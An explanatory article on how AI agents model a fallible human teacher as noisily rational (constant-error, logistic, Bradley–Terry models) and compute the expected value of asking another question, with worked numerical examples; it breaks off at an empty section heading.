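# Modelling a human teacher as noisily rational when estimating the value of asking for more feedback

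## An agent that does not know what its teacher wants

Preference elicitation is the study of how a machine can find out what a person wants so that it can choose well for them. The machine, or *agent*, may be a robot, an assistant built on a language model, or a program that recommends medical tests. The person is its *teacher*, who may show the agent what to do, compare options, rate them or give permission. Teachers make mistakes, so researchers usually model the teacher as *noisily rational*, meaning that she picks the best option more often than any other, but not always. How often the agent expects her to make a mistake determines how much it learns from an answer, and so whether another question (a *query*) is worth asking.

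Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, worked through a case from prenatal medicine. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or neither. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage, but the riskier one is more accurate and can be done earlier. Clinicians had often assumed that all patients had the same preferences, which led to a blanket recommendation of testing for women over 35. Chajewska and her co-authors found that the best choice depended heavily on how the individual woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Asking her about every outcome was impractical, because there were more than 70 of them, the standard interview needs a series of questions for each, and people tire.

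Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, considers the general case of a system that has to make a decision for a user whose preferences it does not know. Every question has a cost, which may include the user's time and mental effort and the computing needed to process the answer. The system can safely leave much about those preferences unknown, because some outcomes cannot occur in the case at hand and others barely affect the decision. A question is worth asking if the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the question's cost. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the same rule to communication between people and agents. The agent asks the question with the highest net value and stops when no question has positive net value.

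Language-model assistants face this problem daily because people's requests are often ambiguous. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that weighs asking against acting at each turn. On a benchmark of household tasks, it reached preference-satisfaction rates of 56 to 59 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for an assistant specially trained in when to ask, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Language models played the users in these tests, so the figures are evidence about the method but only weak evidence about people.

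### Utility, policy, value and belief

A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes better, such as 10 for coffee and 4 for tea. For tasks that run over many steps, researchers more often speak of a *reward function*, which attaches numbers to what happens along the way. A robot might earn 10 for each cup it delivers and lose 3 for each spill. The agent is supposed to maximize these numbers without coming to share the person's tastes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and should learn that they want coffee, but should not end up wanting coffee itself. In the paper's formal version, the human knows the reward function and the robot does not, but the robot is scored by that same function.

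A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, such as brewing coffee when the pot is empty and pouring it when the pot is full. The *long-term value* of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Brewing a fresh pot gives no immediate reward, but its long-term value may be high because it makes the next six cups possible. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 received two steps from now is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 now.

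*Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) studies an agent that can ask its human operator what they would do in a given situation. A good operator considers the long-term consequences of an action, so the agent cannot infer the action's immediate reward directly from the answer. It has to infer which reward functions would make that action sensible in the long run.

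A *belief* is a probability distribution over the utility functions the teacher might have, such as a 50 per cent chance that she is a coffee drinker and a 50 per cent chance that she is a tea drinker. An agent acting on its belief takes the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average of the option's utility under each candidate function, weighted by probability. Suppose her favourite drink is worth 10 to her, the other is worth 0, and cocoa is worth 6 either way. Coffee and tea each have an expected utility of 5 and cocoa has 6, so an agent that cannot ask serves cocoa, even though it is not her favourite in either case. Boutilier notes that the agent can find its best decision from the mean utility of each outcome alone, because expected utility is linear in the utilities. The agent still needs the rest of the distribution to judge a question, since the means do not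 show how much an answer might change them.

When an answer arrives, the agent revises its belief by *Bayes' rule*. It multiplies the probability of each candidate utility function *u* by the probability that a teacher with that function would have given this answer, then rescales so that the total is one:

P(u | answer) = P(answer | u) × P(u) / P(answer)

Suppose the teacher prefers either coffee or tea, and names her true favourite nine times in ten. The agent starts at 50–50 and hears "coffee". The hypothesis that she prefers coffee gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the hypothesis that she prefers tea gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 90 and 10 per cent. If she says "tea" the next time, the two answers cancel and the agent's belief returns to 50–50.

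### Two uses for a model of the teacher

The term P(answer | u) is the model of the teacher, and the agent needs it to work out how much evidence an answer provides. The answer "coffee" raised the agent's belief from 50 to 90 per cent because the agent assumed the teacher was right nine times in ten. If it had assumed she was right six times in ten, the same answer would have raised the belief only to 60 per cent.

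The agent uses the model again before it asks a question, to predict the answer. For each possible answer, it multiplies the probability that a candidate teacher would give that answer by the probability that she is the actual teacher, then adds up the results for all candidates. With a belief of 70 per cent in the coffee drinker and the same one-in-ten error rate, the agent expects "coffee" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. It can then work out what it would believe and do after each answer. Without this calculation, it cannot tell whether the question is likely to improve its decision.

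Cohn and his co-authors used the same formula to choose questions and to interpret answers, so the agent interprets an answer exactly as it expected to when it decided to ask. A wrong assumption in that formula therefore harms both steps. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found experimentally that the reliability the agent ascribed to the person changed both what it inferred from her feedback and which kind of feedback it requested.

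With language models, the two uses can become inconsistent. The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built keeps a short list of guesses, in ordinary language, about what the user means. To interpret a conversation, it has a language model score how well each guess fits what the user has said. To look ahead, it has a language model answer as a user with a given intent. Both steps stand in for the same P(answer | u), but nothing forces the scores and the simulated answers to agree. The researchers also made the assistant's model of the user differ from the simulated user in the test, since no assistant will have a true model of a real person.

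### The demonstrator who never errs

Much of this work descends from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour, rather than looking for good behaviour given a reward function, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for "observed, optimal behavior", which assumes that the demonstrator makes no mistakes.

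Under that assumption, every observed action constrains the reward function. If the demonstrator turned left, no other action can have had a higher long-term value, so the agent can rule out every reward function that implies otherwise. Ng and Russell were concerned that too many functions remain. For example, a function that gives the same reward everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so no demonstration can rule it out. They used rules of thumb to choose among the remaining functions. One was to prefer the function that best separates the demonstrated policy from the alternatives. Another, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes, was an adjustable penalty that favours simple functions with rewards in only a few places.

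An agent that assumes its teacher never errs can rule out her true utility function, which is worse than keeping too many candidates. Under this assumption, P(answer | *u*) is zero whenever the answer is not a best option under *u*. If the teacher slips and chooses an option that is not best under her true function, Bayes' rule multiplies that function's probability by zero. Later updates only multiply and rescale the probability, so no amount of evidence can make it positive again. For noisily rational models, Ghosal and colleagues prove that as the assumed reliability grows without bound, the probability of every reward function under which the observed choice was not the best one goes to zero.

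The agent may have no sign that the teacher made a mistake. Suppose a teacher ranks coffee above tea and tea above cocoa, and the agent treats her answers as error-free and starts with all six possible orders equally likely. Asked to choose between coffee and tea, she says "tea" by mistake, which rules out her true order and leaves three others. Asked about coffee and cocoa, she correctly says "coffee". Only one order (tea, coffee, cocoa) fits both answers, so the agent assigns it probability 1. It then has no reason to ask anything more, because it expects no reply to change its mind. If she volunteered a correction, the agent could not update on it, because Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

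An agent that allows for the teacher making independent mistakes one time in ten interprets the same two answers differently. It gives a probability of about 69 per cent to the wrong order it favours and about 8 per cent to the true order. A third answer that puts coffee above tea raises the true order to 30 per cent, level with the wrong one.

Researchers knew early on that people are not this reliable. Chajewska and colleagues themselves report that a significant share of people give inconsistent answers even after training, and that errors are most likely when the person is close to indifferent. Their questions ask the patient to imagine a health condition and a pill that cures it with some probability and otherwise kills painlessly. If a cure counts as 1 and death as 0, a patient who would take the pill at a 90 per cent chance of a cure must value life with the condition at 0.9 or less.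 The algorithm treats 0.9 as a hard upper limit. If her true figure is 0.92 and she misjudged a close call, the algorithm rules out that figure for the rest of the interview. Boutilier's version two years later gives each type of question a fixed rate of false yeses and false noes, which removes the problem, at least for errors at those rates. In 2011, Cohn and his co-authors similarly dropped their earlier assumption that the operator always acts optimally under at least one of the reward functions the agent considers.

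People also depart from optimal behaviour on purpose, in order to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot watches a human make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of both. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working for herself, she would make two paperclips. A robot that began with every weighting equally likely would then conclude that she strongly favours paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but the robot makes 50 of both, worth 50. A robot that assumes her demonstration is flawless will have excluded her true weighting, because making one of each is optimal only for someone who values the two equally, but it still acts well. Excluding the true utility function is dangerous because it can lead to bad decisions, but sometimes the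 remaining candidates still lead to the right one.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) still describes the assumption of a perfect demonstrator as typical of the field. In its alternative, which uses no probabilities, each demonstrator comes with a declared bound on how far her behaviour falls short of the best possible, and the agent keeps the reward functions that are consistent with every bound. The guarantees assume that the declared bounds exclude none of the reward functions the agent is trying to recover. If the bound for even one demonstrator is too tight, the agent can rule out the true function, much as before, and adding demonstrators will not help because each new one can only shrink the set.

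Most researchers instead gave every answer some probability under every candidate utility function. A mistaken answer then lowers the probability the agent assigns to the true one, but later answers can raise it again. However, the agent now needs to know how often, and in what circumstances, its teacher errs, and it seldom will. This raises the questions of how much another answer from a fallible teacher is worth, and what goes wrong when she errs in a different way than the agent assumes.

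## How to model a teacher who usually picks the best option

Researchers also call the model of the teacher, P(answer | *u*), a *response model*. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) compares several such models for *choice queries*, in which the agent shows the teacher *k* options and asks which one she prefers. The models differ in how often she errs and in whether she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

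### Perfect choice and constant error

Under *perfect choice*, the teacher picks the option with the highest utility with probability 1 and every other option with probability 0. This is the assumption that lets a single slip rule out her true utility function. The simplest repair is the *constant-error model*, which gives every inferior option the same small probability ε:

P(best option | u) = 1 − (k − 1)ε

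P(any other option | u) = ε

The rate ε must be below 1/k, or the best option would not be the most likely answer. If several options tie for best, they share the remaining probability equally.

Suppose coffee is worth 10 to the teacher, tea 9 and cocoa 5, and ε is 0.1. She picks coffee 80 per cent of the time and tea and cocoa 10 per cent each, so she is as likely to choose cocoa, which is worth 5 less than coffee, as tea, which is worth 1 less. She also errs more often when she has more options, from 10 per cent of the time with two to 40 per cent with five.

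The constant-error model suits slips unrelated to the stakes, such as pressing the wrong button. But it lets the agent learn only which option the teacher likes best, not by how much. If she picks coffee over tea nine times in ten, she may slightly prefer coffee or she may detest tea, and the model gives both explanations the same probability.

### Logistic choice

A *Boltzmann-rational* teacher chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility:

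P(x | u) = exp(β u(x)) / Σ exp(β u(y))

The sum runs over all the options *y* in the set, including *x*. The rationality parameter β sets how reliable she is. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. With two options, the formula reduces to the logistic function of the difference in utility, which is why researchers also call it *logistic choice*:

P(x over y | u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(x) − u(y)]))

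When two options differ by 1/β, the chance of a mistake is 1/(1 + e), or about 27 per cent. When they differ by 5/β, it is 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.7 per cent. With β = 1, the teacher in the example picks tea over coffee 27 per cent of the time, but cocoa over coffee less than 1 per cent of the time.

The agent therefore learns more from an answer when the options differ more in value. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that the teacher values coffee over tea by 1 or tea over coffee by 1. With β = 1, the answer "coffee" raises the probability that the teacher prefers coffee from 50 to 73 per cent. If the difference were 5 instead of 1, the same answer would raise it above 99 per cent. Under the constant-error model with ε = 0.1, it would rise to 90 per cent in both cases.

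The formula depends only on the product of β and the utilities, so doubling every utility and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. So does adding the same amount to every utility. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. Ghosal and colleagues note that researchers often leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. This is harmless if the agent can rescale the reward function to fit the answers. But if the candidate utility functions come on a fixed scale, for instance because the agent has to weigh them against the disutility of asking, then setting β to 1 assumes a particular level of teacher reliability.

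### Utility plus noise

The logistic formula also describes a teacher who always picks what looks best to her at that moment, but whose impression of each option is off by a random amount. Economists call this a *random utility model*. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed an early version in 1927, with normally distributed noise. If the noise on each option is independent and has standard deviation σ, the difference between two noise terms is normal with standard deviation σ√2. Therefore

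P(x over y | u) = Φ([u(x) − u(y)] / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

To get logistic choice, the noise has to follow a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. With scale 1/β, the probability that the noise falls below *t* is exp(−exp(−βt)). Suppose the noisy utility of option *x* comes out at *t*. Its probability density there is

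β exp(−β[t − u(x)]) × exp(−exp(−β[t − u(x)]))

The teacher picks *x* if every other option comes out below *t*. For an option *y*, the probability of this is exp(−exp(−β[t − u(y)])). Multiplying the density by these probabilities gives

β exp(βu(x)) × exp(−βt) × exp(−S exp(−βt))

where S is the sum of exp(βu(y)) over all the options, including *x*. Integrating over every possible *t*, with the substitution z = exp(−βt), leaves exp(βu(x))/S, which is the logistic formula. For two options there is a shorter route, which Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) take in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*: the difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution. They credit the general setup to the psychologist Duncan Luce (1959) and the economist Daniel McFadden (1973).

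Normal and Gumbel noise give similar mistake rates when two options are close in value, but not when they are far apart. If both models give a mistake rate of 27 per cent at a difference of 1/β, then at 5/β the logistic model gives 0.7 per cent and the normal model 0.1 per cent. An agent that assumes normal noise assigns a lower probability to blunders on easy questions, so it will react more strongly to an apparent one. The normal model also has no simple formula for more than two options, which is partly why logistic choice is more common.

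Noise in the teacher's choices can come from reasons the agent does not know about as well as from mistakes. For example, she may ask for tea instead of her usual coffee because she has a sore throat. The same formula describes both cases, but the agent should serve coffee if she misjudged and tea if she really wants it today. It cannot tell which is true from choice probabilities alone.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the same formula without a noise term. They suppose the agent knows only how far, on average, the teacher's choices fall short of the best available reward. Of all the distributions over choices with that average shortfall, they take the one with the highest *entropy*, which assumes the least beyond what the agent knows. This is the Boltzmann distribution, and β is smaller when the shortfall is larger.

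They go too far in calling the result equivalent to *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. A person who accepts any drink worth at least 8 will never choose cocoa, whereas a Boltzmann-rational teacher sometimes will. The derivation makes the logistic formula a sensible default, but it is not evidence about how people choose. The β it yields also depends on the options. When the teacher chooses between coffee and tea with β = 1, she loses 0.27 on average. For the same average loss when she chooses between coffee and cocoa, β would have to be about 0.57.

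### Luce's axiom and duplicate options

Under Luce's *choice axiom*, the relative probability of choosing one option over another does not depend on which other options are available. Logistic choice satisfies the axiom because dividing one option's probability by another's cancels the denominator they share. In the drinks example with β = 1, the odds of tea against cocoa are about 55 to 1 whether or not the agent also offers coffee. The constant-error model violates the axiom. With ε = 0.1, tea and cocoa are equally likely when coffee is available, but without coffee the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of tea.

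Viappiani and Boutilier list the axiom among the reasonable requirements for a response model, but also call it one of the more controversial axioms in the theory of choice. The standard counterexample is a commuter who likes driving and taking the red bus equally, and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. If she does not care about colour, she should still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The logistic formula instead gives each of the three options a probability of one third, because their utilities are equal. The error comes from the Gumbel derivation, which assumes that each option's noise is independent, but whatever draws her to the red bus on a given morning would also draw her to the blue one.

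An agent that assumes logistic choice will see this commuter choose the car twice as often as either bus and infer that driving is worth about 0.69/β more to her, although she is indifferent. The same problem can arise when the options are a robot's possible movements, because many of them are usually near-duplicates.

### Behaviour over time

A demonstrator makes many choices in a row, and each one affects what she can do later. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore put the long-term value of an action in the exponent instead of its immediate reward:

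P(action a in state s | R) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a, R))

Here *R* is a candidate reward function and Q* is the action's long-term value under it. Suppose turning left earns 10 two steps from now, worth 8.1 today at a discount factor of 0.9, while turning right earns 7 at once and nothing later. With β = 1, the demonstrator turns left 75 per cent of the time. If the exponent contained only immediate rewards, 0 for left and 7 for right, the probability of a left turn would be below one in a thousand.

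Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximize reward, not exploring, and that her way of acting does not change over time. These assumptions let them multiply the probabilities of her actions, which adds up the Q* values in the exponent, and apply Bayes' rule to get a belief over reward functions. They also show that Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm is a special case. If the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, that algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards near zero.

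Experiments tested the method on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator had not quite finished learning the task and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead, so neither followed the Boltzmann formula exactly. The method still recovered rewards and policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm did.

Another approach treats the whole demonstration as a choice of one *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions, with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published by Brian Ziebart and three co-authors in 2008, takes a similar approach, defining a single distribution over entire decision sequences and applying it to navigation and driving. Ghosal and colleagues object to modelling demonstrations this way when chance plays a part. Someone who buys a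 lottery ticket, for example, does not choose the trajectory in which it wins.

Another approach models demonstrations action by action, using *soft* action values. These values are calculated on the assumption that the demonstrator will keep choosing noisily, and they include a bonus for the randomness of those later choices. When β is 1, there is no discounting and the environment is deterministic, the probabilities of the individual actions multiply to give the trajectory formula.

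For comparisons, the usual model is logistic choice applied to the total reward of each trajectory. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare video clips, one to two seconds long, of agents playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots. They modelled the chance that a person prefers one clip as

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = exp(Σ r₁) / (exp(Σ r₁) + exp(Σ r₂))

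where Σ r₁ and Σ r₂ are the sums of the rewards in each clip. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Christiano and his co-authors liken it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

The formula adds up the rewards in each clip, so it predicts fewer mistakes with longer clips. If one clip earns 0.1 more per step than the other, the predicted error rate is 27 per cent for 10-step clips but below 1 per cent for 50-step clips. Real viewers might lose track of a long clip, so a value of β that fits short clips may not fit long ones.

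### Feedback as a choice from an implicit set

People also teach in ways that do not look like choices, such as pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the robot off. Jeon and colleagues treat these as choices too. The designer then has to specify the options the teacher could have chosen and the robot behaviour, or behaviours, that each one stands for. They call this mapping from options to behaviours the *grounding*. The logistic formula applies to the reward of an option's behaviour, or to the average reward if the option stands for several.

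| Feedback | What the teacher could have chosen | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two trajectories on show | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Any trajectory she could have shown | That trajectory |
| Push on a robot's arm | Any push she could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to include the new position |
| Switching off | Switching off or doing nothing | Staying put from then on, or finishing the planned path |
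| Instruction | Any instruction the robot knows | An even mix of the trajectories that fit the words |
| Reward or punishment | Either of the two | What the robot did, or what she had expected it to do |

The options a teacher passes over are also evidence about what she wants. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. But a teacher who wanted it to stand still would probably have told it to, so the instruction is evidence that she wants something else. Similarly, a teacher may punish a robot because she expected better, even if she doesn't think it did something bad.

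This approach lets the agent combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, each with its own β, provided the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the kind of feedback the teacher chooses is also informative. If she switches the robot off when she could have corrected it, she presumably thought a correction would not be enough.

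The weakness, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody observes an implicit set of options, so the designer may get it wrong. For an off switch, for example, they compare stopping now with never stopping, while Ghosal and colleagues let the teacher choose any moment at which to stop.

Suppose a robot's plan earns 2, then 2 more, and then loses 9 by knocking over a vase, and the teacher stops it just before the vase. If staying put earns nothing, she has chosen a total of 4 over a total of −5. With β = 1, Jeon and colleagues' model, which compares only these two options, gives her choice a probability of 99.99 per cent. Ghosal and colleagues' model gives it 87 per cent because it also includes the options of stopping a step earlier, for a total of 2, or before the robot moved at all. Including these options also lets the agent infer that the second step was worth having, since she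 waited for it.

### Mixed models and simulated teachers

Under pure logistic choice, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in reward between the options grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because a person has some constant chance of error even when the answer is obvious. In their 2017 experiments, they assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Half of those random answers will be right by luck, so the chance of a mistake never drops below 5 per cent. A single answer can therefore shift the odds between two reward functions by at most a factor of 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05), whereas under pure logistic choice there is no limit.

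The table shows the chance that the teacher picks the worse of two options. The normal model is scaled to match the logistic model at a difference of 1/β.

| Difference in utility | Constant error, ε = 0.1 | Logistic | Normal noise | Logistic with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/β | 10% | 26.9% | 26.9% | 29.2% |
| 2/β | 10% | 11.9% | 10.9% | 15.7% |
| 5/β | 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
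| 10/β | 10% | 0.005% | almost zero | 5.0% |

Researchers also use response models to simulate teachers, because human answers are slow to collect and nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to score the agent against it. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with a simulated teacher that compares two clips. If neither clip earns enough reward, the teacher skips the question. If their rewards are nearly equal, it labels them equal. Otherwise it makes a logistic choice, which may give more weight to the end of a clip, and then flips its answer with probability ε.

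Lee and colleagues created six teachers by changing one setting at a time. The first is perfect, the second chooses logistically with β = 1, and the third flips 10 per cent of otherwise perfect answers, which is the constant-error model for two options. The fourth skips questions, and the fifth declares ties. The sixth discounts earlier events by a factor of 0.9 per step, so an event ten steps before the end of a clip counts about a third as much as one at the end.

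Lee and colleagues then trained two learning algorithms with these teachers on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Neither algorithm had information about how its teacher erred. Both often did poorly with the two teachers who could give wrong labels, the logistic teacher and the one who flipped answers. On the harder task of making a four-legged robot walk, teachers who skipped questions or declared ties were more useful than the perfect teacher, who had to pick a winner every time. Lee and colleagues caution that no single setting may match real human behaviour.

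Later papers still use such teachers. *RIME* (2024) reuses the perfect teacher, the one who declares ties and the one who flips answers. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) uses a Boltzmann-rational teacher, with β set so that about 95 per cent of her answers agree with the true reward function. That figure also depends on the questions, since the same teacher would agree less often if the options in every comparison were close in value. A good result with a simulated teacher shows that a method can cope with the errors programmed into that teacher, but real people may make different errors.

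### Preference learning for language models

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which annotators compare two replies to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model names Jacob Zuma, another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the user prefers the second reply. According to their survey, the Bradley–Terry model (which they call Bradley–Terry–Luce) is still widely used for such data. Developers fit a *reward model*, usually a language model that outputs a single score, so that the differences between scores best predict the annotators' choices. This produces one best-fitting reward function rather than a probability distribution over possible ones, so an agent would need an additional method to estimate the value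 of asking for another answer.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the separate reward model but still uses Bradley–Terry to model the annotator's choices. It treats a reply as having a high reward if the trained model is more likely to produce it than the original model was, and it adjusts the trained model until these implied rewards best fit the annotator's comparisons. The β in DPO's formula sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the original model, not how reliable the annotator is.

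Both methods usually pool answers from many annotators as if they came from one teacher. Some researchers give each annotator a separate rationality parameter, and more recent work lets that parameter vary with the type of prompt. Neither approach helps if annotators want different things. Suppose one annotator ranks coffee above tea above cocoa, another ranks tea above cocoa above coffee, and a third ranks cocoa above coffee above tea. Majorities of two to one then prefer coffee to tea, tea to cocoa, and cocoa to coffee.

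No set of scores can reproduce these majorities. Under Bradley–Terry, the logarithm of the odds in each comparison equals the difference between two scores, and the differences around any cycle must add up to zero. Here, as in a similar example from Dong and colleagues, each comparison contributes log 2, so the sum is 3 log 2. The best fit gives all three drinks the same score and predicts a tie in every comparison. Liu and colleagues describe newer methods that drop the single score and work directly with the probability that people prefer one reply to another. These methods can represent such a cycle, but without a utility function the agent cannot calculate the expected utility gain of a question.

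## What one more answer is worth

The *expected utility gain* of a question is how much the agent expects the answer to improve its decision. Decision theorists usually call this the *expected value of information*. It has the same units as utility, so the agent can compare it directly with the utility it would lose by asking.

Ronald Howard set out the idea in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* (2016) retells one of his examples. A construction company is bidding for a government contract that goes to the lowest sealed bid, and a spy offers to reveal the lowest competing bid. Suppose the work would cost the company 100, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be 110 or 130. Without the spy, the company can bid just under 110 and earn about 10 for certain, or bid just under 130 and earn about 30 half the time, which averages 15. If the company knew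 the rival bid, it would always bid just below that amount and earn about 10 or 30, which averages 20. The spy's report is therefore worth up to 5.

Chajewska and colleagues used the same reasoning to choose questions about a patient's preferences. Their agent stops asking when the expected loss from its recommendation falls below a set threshold. Boutilier wrote that the field had hardly explored how to weigh the effort of asking against the quality of the decision, and called their work the main exception.

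### The calculation, step by step

To value a question, the agent goes through five steps:

1. For each possible answer, use the model of the teacher to work out how likely she is to give it.
2. Update the belief as if she had given that answer.
3. Find the option with the highest expected utility under the updated belief.
4. Average these highest expected utilities, weighting each by the probability of its answer.
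5. Subtract the expected utility of the best option under the present belief, which is the value of deciding now.

As a formula, with EU for expected utility and *x* for an option:

Gain(question) = Σ P(answer) × max EU(x | answer) − max EU(x)

The sum is over the possible answers, and each maximum is over the options. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, call the sum the question's *expected posterior utility*.

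Suppose an agent has to choose between options A and B for its teacher. With probability 0.6, A is worth 10 to her and B is worth 0. With probability 0.4, the values are reversed. If the agent decides now, it picks A and expects 0.6 × 10 = 6. It could instead ask her which option she prefers, and it assumes she gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time.

| | She answers "A" | She answers "B" |
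|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42 |
| Updated probability that A is better | 0.54 / 0.58 = 93.1% | 0.06 / 0.42 = 14.3% |
| Best decision | A | B |
| Expected utility of that decision | 9.31 | 8.57 |

The average is 0.58 × 9.31 + 0.42 × 8.57 = 9, so the gain is 9 − 6 = 3. The agent should ask the question if it costs less than 3.

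A quicker calculation gives this figure for any error rate ε. An agent that follows the teacher's answer gets the better option whenever she is right, so it expects 10(1 − ε). Subtracting the 6 it could expect without asking leaves a gain of 4 − 10ε. An answer from a teacher who never errs is therefore worth 4, which is the most any question can be worth in this example because the agent can never get more than 10. The gain falls to 1 at an error rate of 30 per cent and to zero at 40 per cent.

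The formula gives a negative number when the teacher errs more than 40 per cent of the time, but it no longer applies there because the agent doesn't follow the answer. For example, if the teacher errs 45 per cent of the time and says "B", the probability that A is better falls only from 60 to 55 per cent, so the agent still picks A and the answer is worth nothing.

The threshold is 40 per cent because that is the agent's chance of being wrong if it picks A without asking. With two options and fixed stakes, a single answer helps only if the teacher is less likely to be wrong than the agent's best guess. An agent already 90 per cent sure of A would gain nothing from one answer by a teacher who is wrong 10 per cent of the time, though several such answers together could still change its choice.

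### Why the gain is never negative

Suppose the agent asks its question but will pick A whatever the teacher says. With a 10 per cent error rate, A is worth 9.31 after the answer "A" and 1.43 after the answer "B". Weighting these values by the probabilities of the two answers gives 0.58 × 9.31 + 0.42 × 1.43 = 6, which is what A was worth before the question. The two figures always match, because the agent's possible updated beliefs, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is, average to its present belief.

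After each answer, an agent that listens picks the best option under its updated belief, which is at least as good as the option it would have picked without asking. This holds for every answer, so the average gain from asking cannot be below zero. *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems* (Cohn, 2016) proves this with Jensen's inequality, which here means that an average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages.

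The gain is zero when the agent's current choice would still be the best, or tied for best, after every possible answer. Cohn imagines an agent that recommends homes in Boston and has little idea how its user feels about high altitudes. Her answer could remove much of this uncertainty, but it wouldn't change the recommendation because altitude isn't relevant in Boston.

Asking can leave the agent worse off even when the expected gain is positive. In the running example, there is a 6 per cent chance that the teacher prefers A but says "B" by mistake, so the agent switches to B and loses 10. There is a 36 per cent chance that she prefers B and says so, and the agent gains 10 by switching. The expected gain is therefore 3.6 − 0.6 = 3. These probabilities come from the agent's model of the teacher. If she errs more than 40 per cent of the time, an agent that trusts her answers will do worse on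 average than one that never asks.

### When less is at stake

Suppose the better option in the running example is worth only 1 instead of 10. If the teacher still errs 10 per cent of the time, the gain shrinks in proportion, from 3 to 0.3. But a Boltzmann-rational teacher makes more mistakes when less is at stake. With β = 0.22, her error rate is 1/(1 + e^2.2), or about 10 per cent, when the better option is worth 10, and 1/(1 + e^0.22), or about 44.5 per cent, when it is worth 1. The second rate is above the 40 per cent threshold, so her answer in that case is worth nothing.

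The table gives the gain from one answer at different stakes, with the agent's belief still at 60–40.

| Value of the better option | Boltzmann error rate, β = 0.22 | Gain, Boltzmann teacher | Gain, constant 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.5% | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 39.2% | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 25.0% | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10.0% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 7.8 | 6.0 |

The Boltzmann teacher's answer has value only when the stakes exceed about 1.8. The two models agree at stakes of 10 because this value of β gives them the same error rate there. An agent that assumes constant error values questions more than one that assumes Boltzmann error when the stakes are below 10, and less when they are above 10. If asking carries a penalty of 0.2, the agent that assumes constant error would ask when the stakes are 1, and the other would not.

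### Expected Myopic Gain

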